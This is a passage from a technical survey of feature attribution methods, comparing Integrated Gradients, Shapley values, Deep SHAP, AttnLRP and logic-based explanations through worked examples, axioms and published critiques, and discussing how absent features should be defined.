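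Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree for every baseline and input if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no variable has a power above one, and an additively separable function is a sum of functions of one variable each. The firm's spending is multilinear, so both methods attribute about 8.6 of the rise of 86 to quantity, 62.3 to price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

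Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ only when a feature acts nonlinearly within an interaction, as x₁ does in x₁² × x₂. They agree on x₁² + x₂, which is curved but has no interaction, and on x₁ × x₂, which has an interaction but is linear in each feature. Even when a feature does act nonlinearly within an interaction, the methods may agree for a particular baseline. For x₁² × x₂², both split the output equally when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). When the baseline is (1, 0) and the input is (2, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns about 1.17 to x₁ and 2.83 to x₂, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5. A neural network repeatedly applies nonlinear functions to sums of many inputs, so we should expect some difference between the methods in almost any real network.

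The minimum is the hardest case to judge. Integrated Gradients credits the feature that limits the output, which is sensible if the question is what to increase. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, it gives zero to x₂, even though removing x₂ would reduce the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". The attribution can also change abruptly. If x₁ rises to 4, x₂ becomes the smaller number and x₁'s attribution drops from 1 to 0, although raising x₁ has raised the output from 1 to 3. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

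### What singles out Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed a uniqueness result comparable to the one behind SHAP. They define a path method as one that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums of models) and the dummy axiom, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike.

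Both halves of the argument failed. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the first failure to a theorem borrowed from cost sharing. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative, but a neural network's output can fall as an input rises, and its attributions can be negative. Without those restrictions, a path that doubles back on itself also satisfies the axioms. For x₁ × x₂, one such path goes once around the square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). It assigns −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the negative share makes little sense because increasing x₁ never lowers the output anywhere in the square. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the second half fails because other paths can satisfy the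 symmetry condition by following the straight line only in the cases the condition covers.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first half of the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving any feature from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no feature may receive a negative attribution. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are those that average attributions over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. Integrated Gradients uses one such path. Shapley values with a single baseline average over n! of them, each changing one feature at a time. The repaired theorem therefore covers both methods, and separating them requires further axioms.

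*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose two people invest 5 and 1, and the payoff is the cube of the total, 216. Integrated Gradients assigns them 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley values, which Sundararajan and Najmi also computed, are 170 and 46. The small investor gets 46 per unit invested and the large one only 34, although each unit adds equally to the total. The other axioms in this set are completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity and indifference to units of measurement (such as Celsius or Fahrenheit).

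Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is everywhere at least as sensitive to one feature as to another, the first receives at least as much attribution per unit of change. The axiom resembles Young's condition for Shapley values. Integrated gradients is also the only method that satisfies it together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. The axiom applies to smooth functions, and an extended version covers networks with ReLUs. The two investors' money has identical gradients everywhere, so this axiom too requires equal payment per unit.

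Another characterisation of Integrated Gradients uses products of powers. The method divides such a product in proportion to the powers, so for x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ receives 100/101 of the output and x₂ receives 1/101. Shapley values give each variable half, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive given the structure of the function. Integrated Gradients is the only method that divides these products in proportion to the powers and whose attributions converge as polynomials approximate a smooth function more closely.

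Whether these axioms are compelling depends on the application. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model. It is persuasive when features are interchangeable amounts of one thing, such as money, but less so when they are as different as age and blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish Shapley values by another axiom, demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates this axiom in the example of the minimum, where x₁'s attribution fell from 1 to 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

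### Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP

Two methods named after SHAP use backpropagation. One of them, Deep SHAP, computes Shapley values for each small component of a network, such as an activation function or a maximum, and divides them by the changes in that component's inputs relative to the reference. It multiplies the resulting slopes, called multipliers, backwards through the network, as DeepLIFT does, and then multiplies by the change in each feature. According to *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), under the Rescale rule the method computes an exact SHAP value for the nonlinear step and passes it back linearly through the weighted sum that feeds it.

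Deep SHAP may not give exact Shapley values for a whole network even when it computes them exactly for each part. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of the product x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. By symmetry, each Shapley value is 1/3. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₃, Deep SHAP assigns 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 to each of the others. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classifies Deep SHAP as a biased estimator, meaning that its error remains no matter how many background inputs it uses.

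Deep SHAP is exact for linear models, for sums of one-variable functions, and when a single component combines the features directly, as in the profit game, where the output is one maximum. It can go wrong when features mix before a nonlinear step. In the image neuron that a reviewer described to Lundberg and Lee, two opposing pixels have Shapley values of +0.5 and −0.5. Before the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, its total is −1 whether both pixels are present or both are absent, so Deep SHAP under the Rescale rule assigns zero to each. Integrated Gradients also assigns them zero, because the total stays at −1 along its straight-line path. These zeros match the reviewer's intuition but hide the second pixel's suppressing effect.

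The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows that this is the wrong reference for a nonlinear model, because the Shapley value computed with background data is an average of the Shapley values computed against each background input separately. The later version therefore compares the input being explained with each background input and averages the results.

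Gradient SHAP, the other hybrid, draws a random background input, picks a random point on the line between it and the input being explained, and computes the gradient there. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two inputs and averages over many draws. This average converges to the mean of Integrated Gradients over the background data. That mean equals the Shapley value, with absent features drawn from the same data, if the model belongs to Sun and Sundararajan's class of multilinear plus separable functions, but generally not otherwise. For x₁² × x₂ at (1, 1) with a background of zeros, the Shapley values are 1/2 each, but Gradient SHAP converges to 2/3 and 1/3, so more draws do not remove the error.

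### Propagation rules for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation was difficult to apply to transformers, the networks behind most current language models, because its rules suit weighted sums followed by simple activation functions. A transformer's attention layers mix information from different tokens using weights that are also computed from the tokens, so they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Normalisation layers are also a problem because they divide by a number computed from the data. Some earlier rules avoided the problem with attention by treating its weights as constants, but this leaves out how the network determines which tokens to draw on.

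AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for these operations. Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a token's content, each factor gets half of the relevance. For the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights summing to 1, the method uses a linear approximation at the current input. Relevance passes through normalisation layers unchanged. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also split x₁ × x₂ equally from a zero baseline, which supports the rule for a single product.

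AttnLRP computes the whole attribution in one modified backward pass, without an integration path or sampled coalitions. It lacks implementation invariance because its rules apply to particular operations, and rearranging a formula can change the attribution. No uniqueness theorem covers its combination of rules, so the case for AttnLRP has to rest on its performance in tests.

### Objections and replies

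Saturation is a serious objection to Gradient×Input, and Integrated Gradients largely answers it by including gradients from the part of the path where the output was still changing. But a longer path can also pick up noise, because gradients in deep networks fluctuate sharply from point to point. Lundstrom and colleagues report that people generally blame these fluctuations for speckled attribution maps. One remedy averages the results over slightly noisy copies of the input, and another bends the path to avoid noisy regions, but both add a choice that the axioms do not settle.

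The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is a black image, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a blackbird's feathers receive no attribution even if the network relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. For text they use an all-zero embedding, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

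This objection also applies to Shapley values, because replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing in any coalition. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* demonstrated the bias on a small image classifier. Dark pixels received little attribution with an all-black baseline and much more when attributions were averaged over 1,000 random training images as baselines. Integrated Gradients and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method showed the same bias. Sundararajan and Najmi add that a baseline can be useful because it makes the comparison explicit. An analyst explaining a refused loan can choose a baseline applicant of the same age, so that age receives no attribution.

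The path that Integrated Gradients follows may also pass through meaningless inputs. A photograph at 40% brightness is still recognisable, but a word's embedding scaled to 40% of its length usually corresponds to no word. Defenders of gradients can reply that coalitions are unnatural too. Sundararajan and Najmi contrast the dimmed photographs of Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value's patchworks of real and black pixels, and a sentence with half its words masked is hardly ordinary text. This reply is good for images but weaker for text, because a masked sentence is at least a sequence of tokens that the model can receive.

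In the sickness score example, let 1 mean that a symptom is present and 0 that it is absent. The formula 5 × fever + 5 × cough − 8 × fever × cough then gives the right score for every patient. So does 5 × fever + 5 × cough − 8 × fever² × cough, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. For a patient with both symptoms, Integrated Gradients assigns +1 to each symptom under the first formula, but −1/3 to fever and 7/3 to cough under the second. The formulas differ only when fever takes a value other than 0 or 1, which no patient has. Similarly, two language models could respond identically to every possible text and still receive different gradient attributions. Implementation invariance would not apply, because the models differ on inputs that lie between the embeddings of actual words.

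Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients reduces the problem by following a bent path that stays close to the embeddings of real words. *Week 7* reports better results with this path than with the straight line on sentiment and question-answering tasks. The method cannot remove the problem, because any continuous path between two word embeddings must pass through points that don't correspond to any word.

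## The case against Shapley values as explanations

Defenders of Integrated Gradients and defenders of Shapley values disagree about how to divide a model's output among its features. Other researchers doubt that such a division explains a prediction at all. Some ask which features were enough to produce the prediction, and find that Shapley values can point to the wrong ones. Others ask what a reader can safely conclude from an attribution, or how much a single number per feature leaves out.

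### Features that are enough for a prediction

Logic-based methods explain an output by finding features that guarantee it. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

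Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argued that an irrelevant feature should have a Shapley value of zero and a relevant one should not. A model with two binary features from *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) breaks both rules. To make it concrete, let the first feature be a fixed-price contract, the second a good market, and the output a firm's profit:

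| Contract | Good market | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A firm has a contract and operates in a good market. The contract alone fixes its profit at 1, so the contract is the only abductive explanation and the market is irrelevant.

If all four cases are equally likely, the average profit is 0.5. It is 1 among firms with a contract, 1.5 among firms in a good market, and 1 among firms with both. The contract therefore contributes 0.5 if it is added first and −0.5 if added second, which average to a Shapley value of 0. The good market contributes 1 if it is added first and nothing if added second, which average to 0.5. All the credit goes to the market, which is irrelevant once a firm has a contract, and none to the contract that settles the profit.

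The problem is that the averages include firms without a contract, whose profits have no bearing on what a contract guarantees. If those profits are 1 − 6α in a bad market and 1 + 2α in a good one, the contract gets an attribution of 0 and the market gets α, for any α other than zero (the table uses α = 1/2). Choosing a large enough α therefore makes the market's attribution as large as we like.

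Létoffé and colleagues constructed similar examples with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem is not limited to binary features. Their examples include models whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and models that are infinitely differentiable. In these cases, "the same output" has to mean "the same within a chosen tolerance".

### How often it happens

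A model that works like a switch produces the same problem. Suppose the output copies the second feature when the first is 1, and the third feature when the first is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, copied from the second feature. The third feature is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1 and all three features are relevant, but the first feature, which acts as the switch, has a Shapley value of 0. Decision trees often work this way, because the first feature a tree tests determines which features it tests next.

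Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four binary features, at all 16 inputs each:

| Problem found at one or more inputs | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature scores above or below zero while a relevant one scores zero | 3.96% |

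A function counts here even if only one of its 16 inputs shows the problem, so the rates for individual predictions are lower. The study found 105,184 cases in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, about one for every ten predictions, and 5,728 cases of the combined failure in the last row, about one for every 183.

The researchers also trained small decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% of predictions for one dataset, and in more than half for three others. No relevant feature got a value of zero, so the pattern in the contract example did not appear. These rates weight every possible input equally, including inputs that might never occur in practice.

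A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. The problems are therefore not limited to tiny models, but existence proofs don't show how common they are in large trained models.

### The reply: a different question

A defender of SHAP can reply that it explains how a prediction differs from the average, and was never meant to identify what suffices for it. In the contract example this reply works quite well. As with any background data, the Shapley values average comparisons with individual cases, and here there are only four:

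| Compared with a firm that has | Contract | Good market |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, bad market | +1 | +2 |
| No contract, good market | −1 | 0 |
| A contract, bad market | 0 | 0 |
| A contract, good market | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | +0.5 |

The contract gets zero because it helps in comparison with one firm and hurts in comparison with another, and the two effects cancel. The market's +0.5 comes entirely from the comparison with a firm that had neither advantage, where giving the market some credit is reasonable. The attributions also satisfy every axiom. The market is not a null player, because it changes the average profit when the contract is absent.

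Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's own examples supports the defence. In a function of four features, the irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of −0.17, while each of the three relevant ones has 0.12. The function returns 1 for every input where the irrelevant feature is 1, but for only five of the eight inputs where it is 0, as it is here. The feature's value of 0 therefore made an output of 1 less likely, but the other features produced a 1 anyway. The negative Shapley value reflects this effect well, whereas an abductive explanation would leave the feature out.

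But the reply also limits how people can use SHAP. A manager who reads the scores as a ranking of what mattered for this firm would look at the market, although the firm's profit would change only if it dropped the contract, not if the market changed. If the reply is right, the arithmetic is sound, but people can no longer assume, as they commonly do, that a larger attribution means a greater role in this particular prediction and that a zero means no role.

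Sufficiency is also a demanding standard, because a sufficient set of features must guarantee the output for every possible combination of the other features' values, however unlikely. For a large network, the only sufficient sets may contain nearly all the features.

### Corrected SHAP scores

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), from the same group of researchers, propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function. Their v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from the study of voting, where Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 measuring a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit when it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

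| Prediction | Ordinary Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with contract and good market | 0, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Switch at (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Irrelevant features now always get a score of zero, and relevant ones always get a nonzero score. The scores also work when a model's outputs are categories with no numerical order, such as types of flower, which can't be meaningfully averaged.

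The corrected scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, or by how much. They are never negative, always sum to 1, and are designed to depend only on whether the output changes. If a firm without a contract lost 2 million in a bad market instead of 2, the scores would stay the same. Someone who wants to know why a flat's predicted price is €10,000 below average therefore can't learn from them how many euros each feature accounts for. A model with numerical outputs also needs a tolerance, and a different tolerance can change which sets are sufficient.

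The exact scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, report that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Their program, nuSHAP, averages over random orders of the features. For complex models it also uses an easier test of sufficiency, in which a set of features passes if no row in a sample of inputs matches the original input on those features but has a different output. Marques-Silva and colleagues call the result "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". When an input has hundreds of features, very few rows may match it on even a handful of them, so a small set could pass even though counterexamples exist outside the sample.

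Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They reported "essentially no correlation", but the mean overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 on the four datasets with 4 to 14 features, and from 0.00 to 0.41 on the seven with 42 or more. SHAP's scores were exact on the first four datasets and sampled on the other seven, so estimation error may account for some of the difference between the two groups. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, which their definitions already imply, but it can't show which of them people should use.

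Research on databases raises another doubt about the repair. The usual way to measure how much each record contributed to a query's answer is a Shapley value with the same kind of 0-or-1 value function. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) object that these scores are hard to compute even for simple queries, and hard to interpret because seemingly unrelated records can affect how two records compare. They prefer to list the minimal sets of records that yield the answer and score each record by adding up a weight for each set it belongs to. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) suggested a similar score for models, with more weight for smaller abductive explanations. For the switch at (1, 1, 1), whose abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the second feature would score twice as much as each of the others. It is easy to say what such a score counts, though listing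 every minimal set can take exponential time.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

The contract example works because inputs unlike the one being explained can change its attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*PNAS*, 2024). Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity matters here because, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, it lets each feature's attribution depend only on that feature's own function.

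SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, both have these two properties, so the theorem applies to both. It doesn't apply to plain gradients or LIME, because they are not complete.

The models must come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet but linear models do not. For a linear model, anyone who knows how far a feature is from its average can recover the feature's weight from its attribution and predict the effect of any change to that feature.

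Suppose someone must use an attribution to judge a claim about how the model behaves near the input, such as "raising this feature will raise the output". Any rule for judging the claim has a sensitivity, the probability of accepting it when it is true, and a specificity, the probability of rejecting it when it is false, both taken as the worst case over all models in the class. Flipping a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always accepting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so guessing always yields a sum of 1. By the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can achieve a higher sum.

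Two models with a single feature, x, show why:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose models A and B each take a single feature, x, and the background data contain each of its five values equally often. At x = 3, both models return 3, and both average 2 over the background data. A complete method must attribute the whole difference to the only feature, so x gets +1 in both models. With a single baseline of 0, it gets +3 in both. But raising x to 4 raises A's output to 4 and lowers B's to 2. A reader who sees only the attribution can't tell which model produced it.

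In models with more features, linearity allows this construction to be repeated for each feature separately. A rich class contains models that behave in opposite ways near the input but offset the difference elsewhere, so that their attributions match. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses of attributions: algorithmic recourse (finding changes that would get a person a better decision) and detecting spurious features, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray that a model has learned to rely on.

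The theorem concerns the worst case, when the user knows nothing about the model beyond its class and its attribution, so it would be wrong to summarise it as "SHAP is no better than random guessing". It doesn't show that attributions from a typical trained network are uninformative, or that they fail for every question. For example, completeness guarantees that the attributions still sum to the difference between the output and the average.

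### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn what happens when x goes from 3 to 4, one only needs to run the model at 4. To check whether a classifier relies on a hospital's stamp, one can add or remove the stamp in many images and see whether the predictions change.

If the question concerns a range of possible changes, the user can test a random sample of them. When 5% of the changes would reverse a decision, the chance that 100 random trials find none of these is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A Shapley estimate often needs far more than 100 model runs. Direct testing also has limits, because the user has to know which changes are realistic, rare effects take many trials to find, and the number of combinations grows quickly when several features have to change together.

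Defenders of attributions can reply that nobody deliberately builds networks like model B. If a trained network is nearly linear, or at least its output changes steadily in one direction between the background data and the input, then its attributions do give some information about the effect of nearby changes. This is a fair reply, but it depends on a property of the particular network, and the attribution provides no evidence of that property. Checking for it would require running the model at nearby inputs, which may already answer the original question.

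One could again reply that SHAP compares a prediction with a reference and does not forecast the effect of small changes. This reply is consistent with the theorem, but it rules out using SHAP on its own for recourse, which is one of the main reasons people affected by a decision ask for an explanation. Corrected SHAP scores don't help. They are not complete in the sense the theorem requires, but they give the only feature a score of 1 in both A and B, so they cannot distinguish the two.

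### One number per feature

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, say that earlier critics dealt with practical tools that approximate Shapley values and did not look for fundamental limitations. They cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian, Scheidegger and colleagues, but the description does not fit that paper well. Although some of its objections concern how to fill in absent features, others would apply even if Shapley values were computed exactly and everyone agreed on the value function.

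One of these is that an additive list hides interactions, as it did for the sickness score, and can therefore mislead people who act on it. Suppose a light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. A second model, the dimmer, has the same inputs but simply adds their effects:

| First switch | Second switch | Light | Dimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | 1 | 1 |
| Up | Up | 0 | 0.5 |
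| Down | Down | 0 | 0.5 |
| Down | Up | 1 | 0 |

We explain the first row, using all four rows as background data. The average output is 0.5 in both models, and each switch has a Shapley value of +0.25 in both. Someone who wants less light might decide from these values to flip both switches. Doing so turns the light off completely in the dimmer model but leaves it just as bright as before in the other model.

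Interaction indices are the usual reply to this objection. They extend the Shapley value to pairs or larger groups of features. For features i and j, the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither feature. The second bracket is what the pair adds together beyond what its members add separately. With only two features, S can only be empty. For the light, the index is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For the dimmer, where v is 0.75 with either switch alone, it is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.

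Lundberg, Erion and Lee built this index into SHAP in 2018. In their SHAP interaction values, a feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its share of its interactions. The light and the dimmer have the same Shapley values, but this method gives them different explanations. Each of the light's switches has a main effect of 0, and the pair has an interaction of 0.5. Each of the dimmer's switches has a main effect of 0.25, and there is no interaction.

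Analysts can report the interactions that an additive list hides, but this takes more numbers. Twenty features have 190 pairs, and 100 tokens have 4,950. If the explanation stops at pairs, analysts also have to allocate the effects of interactions among three or more features to the terms they report, and researchers disagree about how to do this.

For the model x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, SHAP interaction values give each pair 1/2 and each feature a main effect of −1/6, although no feature ever lowers the output. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in 2020, gives each pair 1/3 and each feature 0. Both sets of numbers sum to the output of 1. Each index has its own axioms, so the uniqueness that made the Shapley value attractive for single features extends to pairs only after a further choice of axioms.

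Kumar and her co-authors later proposed a different remedy in *Shapley residuals* (2021). They kept the additive list but added a measure of what it leaves out. A feature's residual is zero only if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so it is zero for the dimmer's switches but not for the light's. Readers can see from a nonzero residual that a feature interacts with others, without having to read through thousands of pairs.

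Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values do not suit people's reasons for wanting explanations. People often ask why they got one outcome rather than another, or what they could do to change it. A well-chosen baseline helps with the first question, since a refused applicant can be compared with an approved one, but it helps less with the second.

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and low debt, and refuses someone who has neither. Compared with an approved applicant, the Shapley values are −1/2 for income and −1/2 for debt. Raising income alone would not change the decision, although the values could easily be read as meaning that it would get the applicant halfway to approval. The interaction index adds the missing information, with main effects of −1 and −1 and an interaction of +1. Each shortfall is enough for a refusal, and having both makes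 the refusal no worse. Most applicants would need help turning those three numbers into practical advice. Logic-based explanation offers a more direct answer, the contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the output to change. In this example, the set contains both income and debt.

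## What it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for inputs with some features absent, and researchers disagree about what that output should be.

Suppose a model prices flats from their floor area and number of rooms, and we want to explain its price for a flat of 50 square metres with two rooms. To evaluate the coalition that contains only floor area, we need a price for a 50-square-metre flat with an unspecified number of rooms. There are four common ways to calculate this price. In the formulas below, x_S stands for the values of the present features in this flat, R for the absent features, and X for a random row of the data.

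The baseline value function takes the absent features from a single reference input, x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

If the reference flat has five rooms, the model prices a five-room flat of 50 square metres.

The marginal value function is the earlier default of filling in absent features from the background data, without regard to the present ones, and averaging the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The number of rooms now comes from any flat in the data, so some of the hybrids may have nine rooms in 50 square metres.

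The conditional value function uses only inputs that match the present features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This average covers real flats of 50 square metres, most of which have one to three rooms.

The causal value function asks what would happen if somebody set the present features to their values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value from outside rather than observing it. Setting the features in S changes the distribution of the features they influence, while the others keep their usual distribution. If builders choose the number of rooms to suit the floor area, setting the area to 50 square metres changes the likely number of rooms, but setting the number of rooms to two does not change the likely area.

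The term "interventional" is ambiguous. Many authors use it for the marginal function because that function overwrites some of the model's inputs, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the causal function, which describes interventions on the world.

When features are independent, the marginal and conditional functions are the same. One variant of the marginal function goes further and draws each absent feature from a separate random row, which also removes the correlations among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the model x₁ × x₂ and data in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. When both features are absent, the average output is 0.5 if they are drawn from the same row and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), drawing them separately therefore raises the total to divide between the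 features from 0.5 to 0.75. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this variant the clearest, although it makes impossible combinations even more common.

### The definition in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function. They then offer two optional simplifications:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_R)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R])

The first step assumes that the features are independent, which turns the conditional function into the marginal one. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so its average output equals its output for the average input. The result is a baseline function with the average input as its reference.

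The second step can fail even with one feature. Suppose a model returns 1 for anyone over 60 and 0 for everyone else, and half the people in the background data are 40 and half are 70. The model's average output is 0.5, but its output for the average age, 55, is 0.

In practice, the paper's Kernel SHAP method therefore estimates a different quantity from the one the paper defines, with some sampling error. Some researchers tried to remove the independence assumption, while others argued that the approximation was the right definition.

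### Credit for a feature the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of why the definition of absence matters. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and their shared value is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
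|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ only in the third row. The marginal function sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ at random, so the output still averages 0.5. The conditional function uses only rows where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them.

With the marginal function, x₁ adds 0.5 whenever it joins and x₂ adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. With the conditional function, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

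As in the contract example, Shapley's axioms still hold for the game, because x₂ changes v when it joins first, but a person who asks for an explanation usually cares about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axioms as conditions on f, including that a feature the model ignores must get zero. They prove that the Shapley value with a single baseline is the only method that meets all their conditions, which also include demand monotonicity and indifference to units of measurement.

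The conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. If we leave x₂ out, x₁'s value doubles to 0.5, although the model has not changed.

A second model, g = x₂, returns the same output as f for every input that occurs. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, while the marginal values are 0.5 and 0 for f and 0 and 0.5 for g. The two camps disagree about whether f and g should get the same explanation. Someone who might edit one of the columns needs to know which one the model uses, but the models are indistinguishable to someone who only sees real rows.

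### Why ignore the correlations?

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of a person or object from the number a program receives for it. The two are normally equal, but we could enter a different number. The inputs cause the program's output, and the relevant question is how the output responds when we set some inputs and let the others vary as usual. Overwriting x₁ doesn't change x₂, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary joint distribution. Averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal function. This requires no knowledge of causal relationships in the world, because the only causal claim is that a program's inputs determine its output.

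On this view, better estimates of the conditional function move SHAP further from what it should compute. Janzing and colleagues say this explicitly and name the improvements they mean.

Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection. The simplest way to compute a conditional average is to average the model's output over the training rows that match the input on the present features. If every value in the input is unique, as often happens with continuous measurements, the only matching row is the input itself. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Averaging over orders therefore gives all features equal shares, regardless of the model.

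One test of conditional values used records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The linear model used only three of the features, but the conditional values also credited the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. This happened because the estimator counted only rows that matched exactly, and a better estimator can avoid the problem. Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how "nearby" is defined. The credit to unused features would remain even with unlimited data, as the example with two identical columns shows.

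### Why insist on realistic inputs?

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treat absence differently. They argue that v(S) should be our best guess at the model's output when we know only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. For example, if we know that a flat has 50 square metres, our guess at its price should give little weight to the possibility that it has nine rooms.

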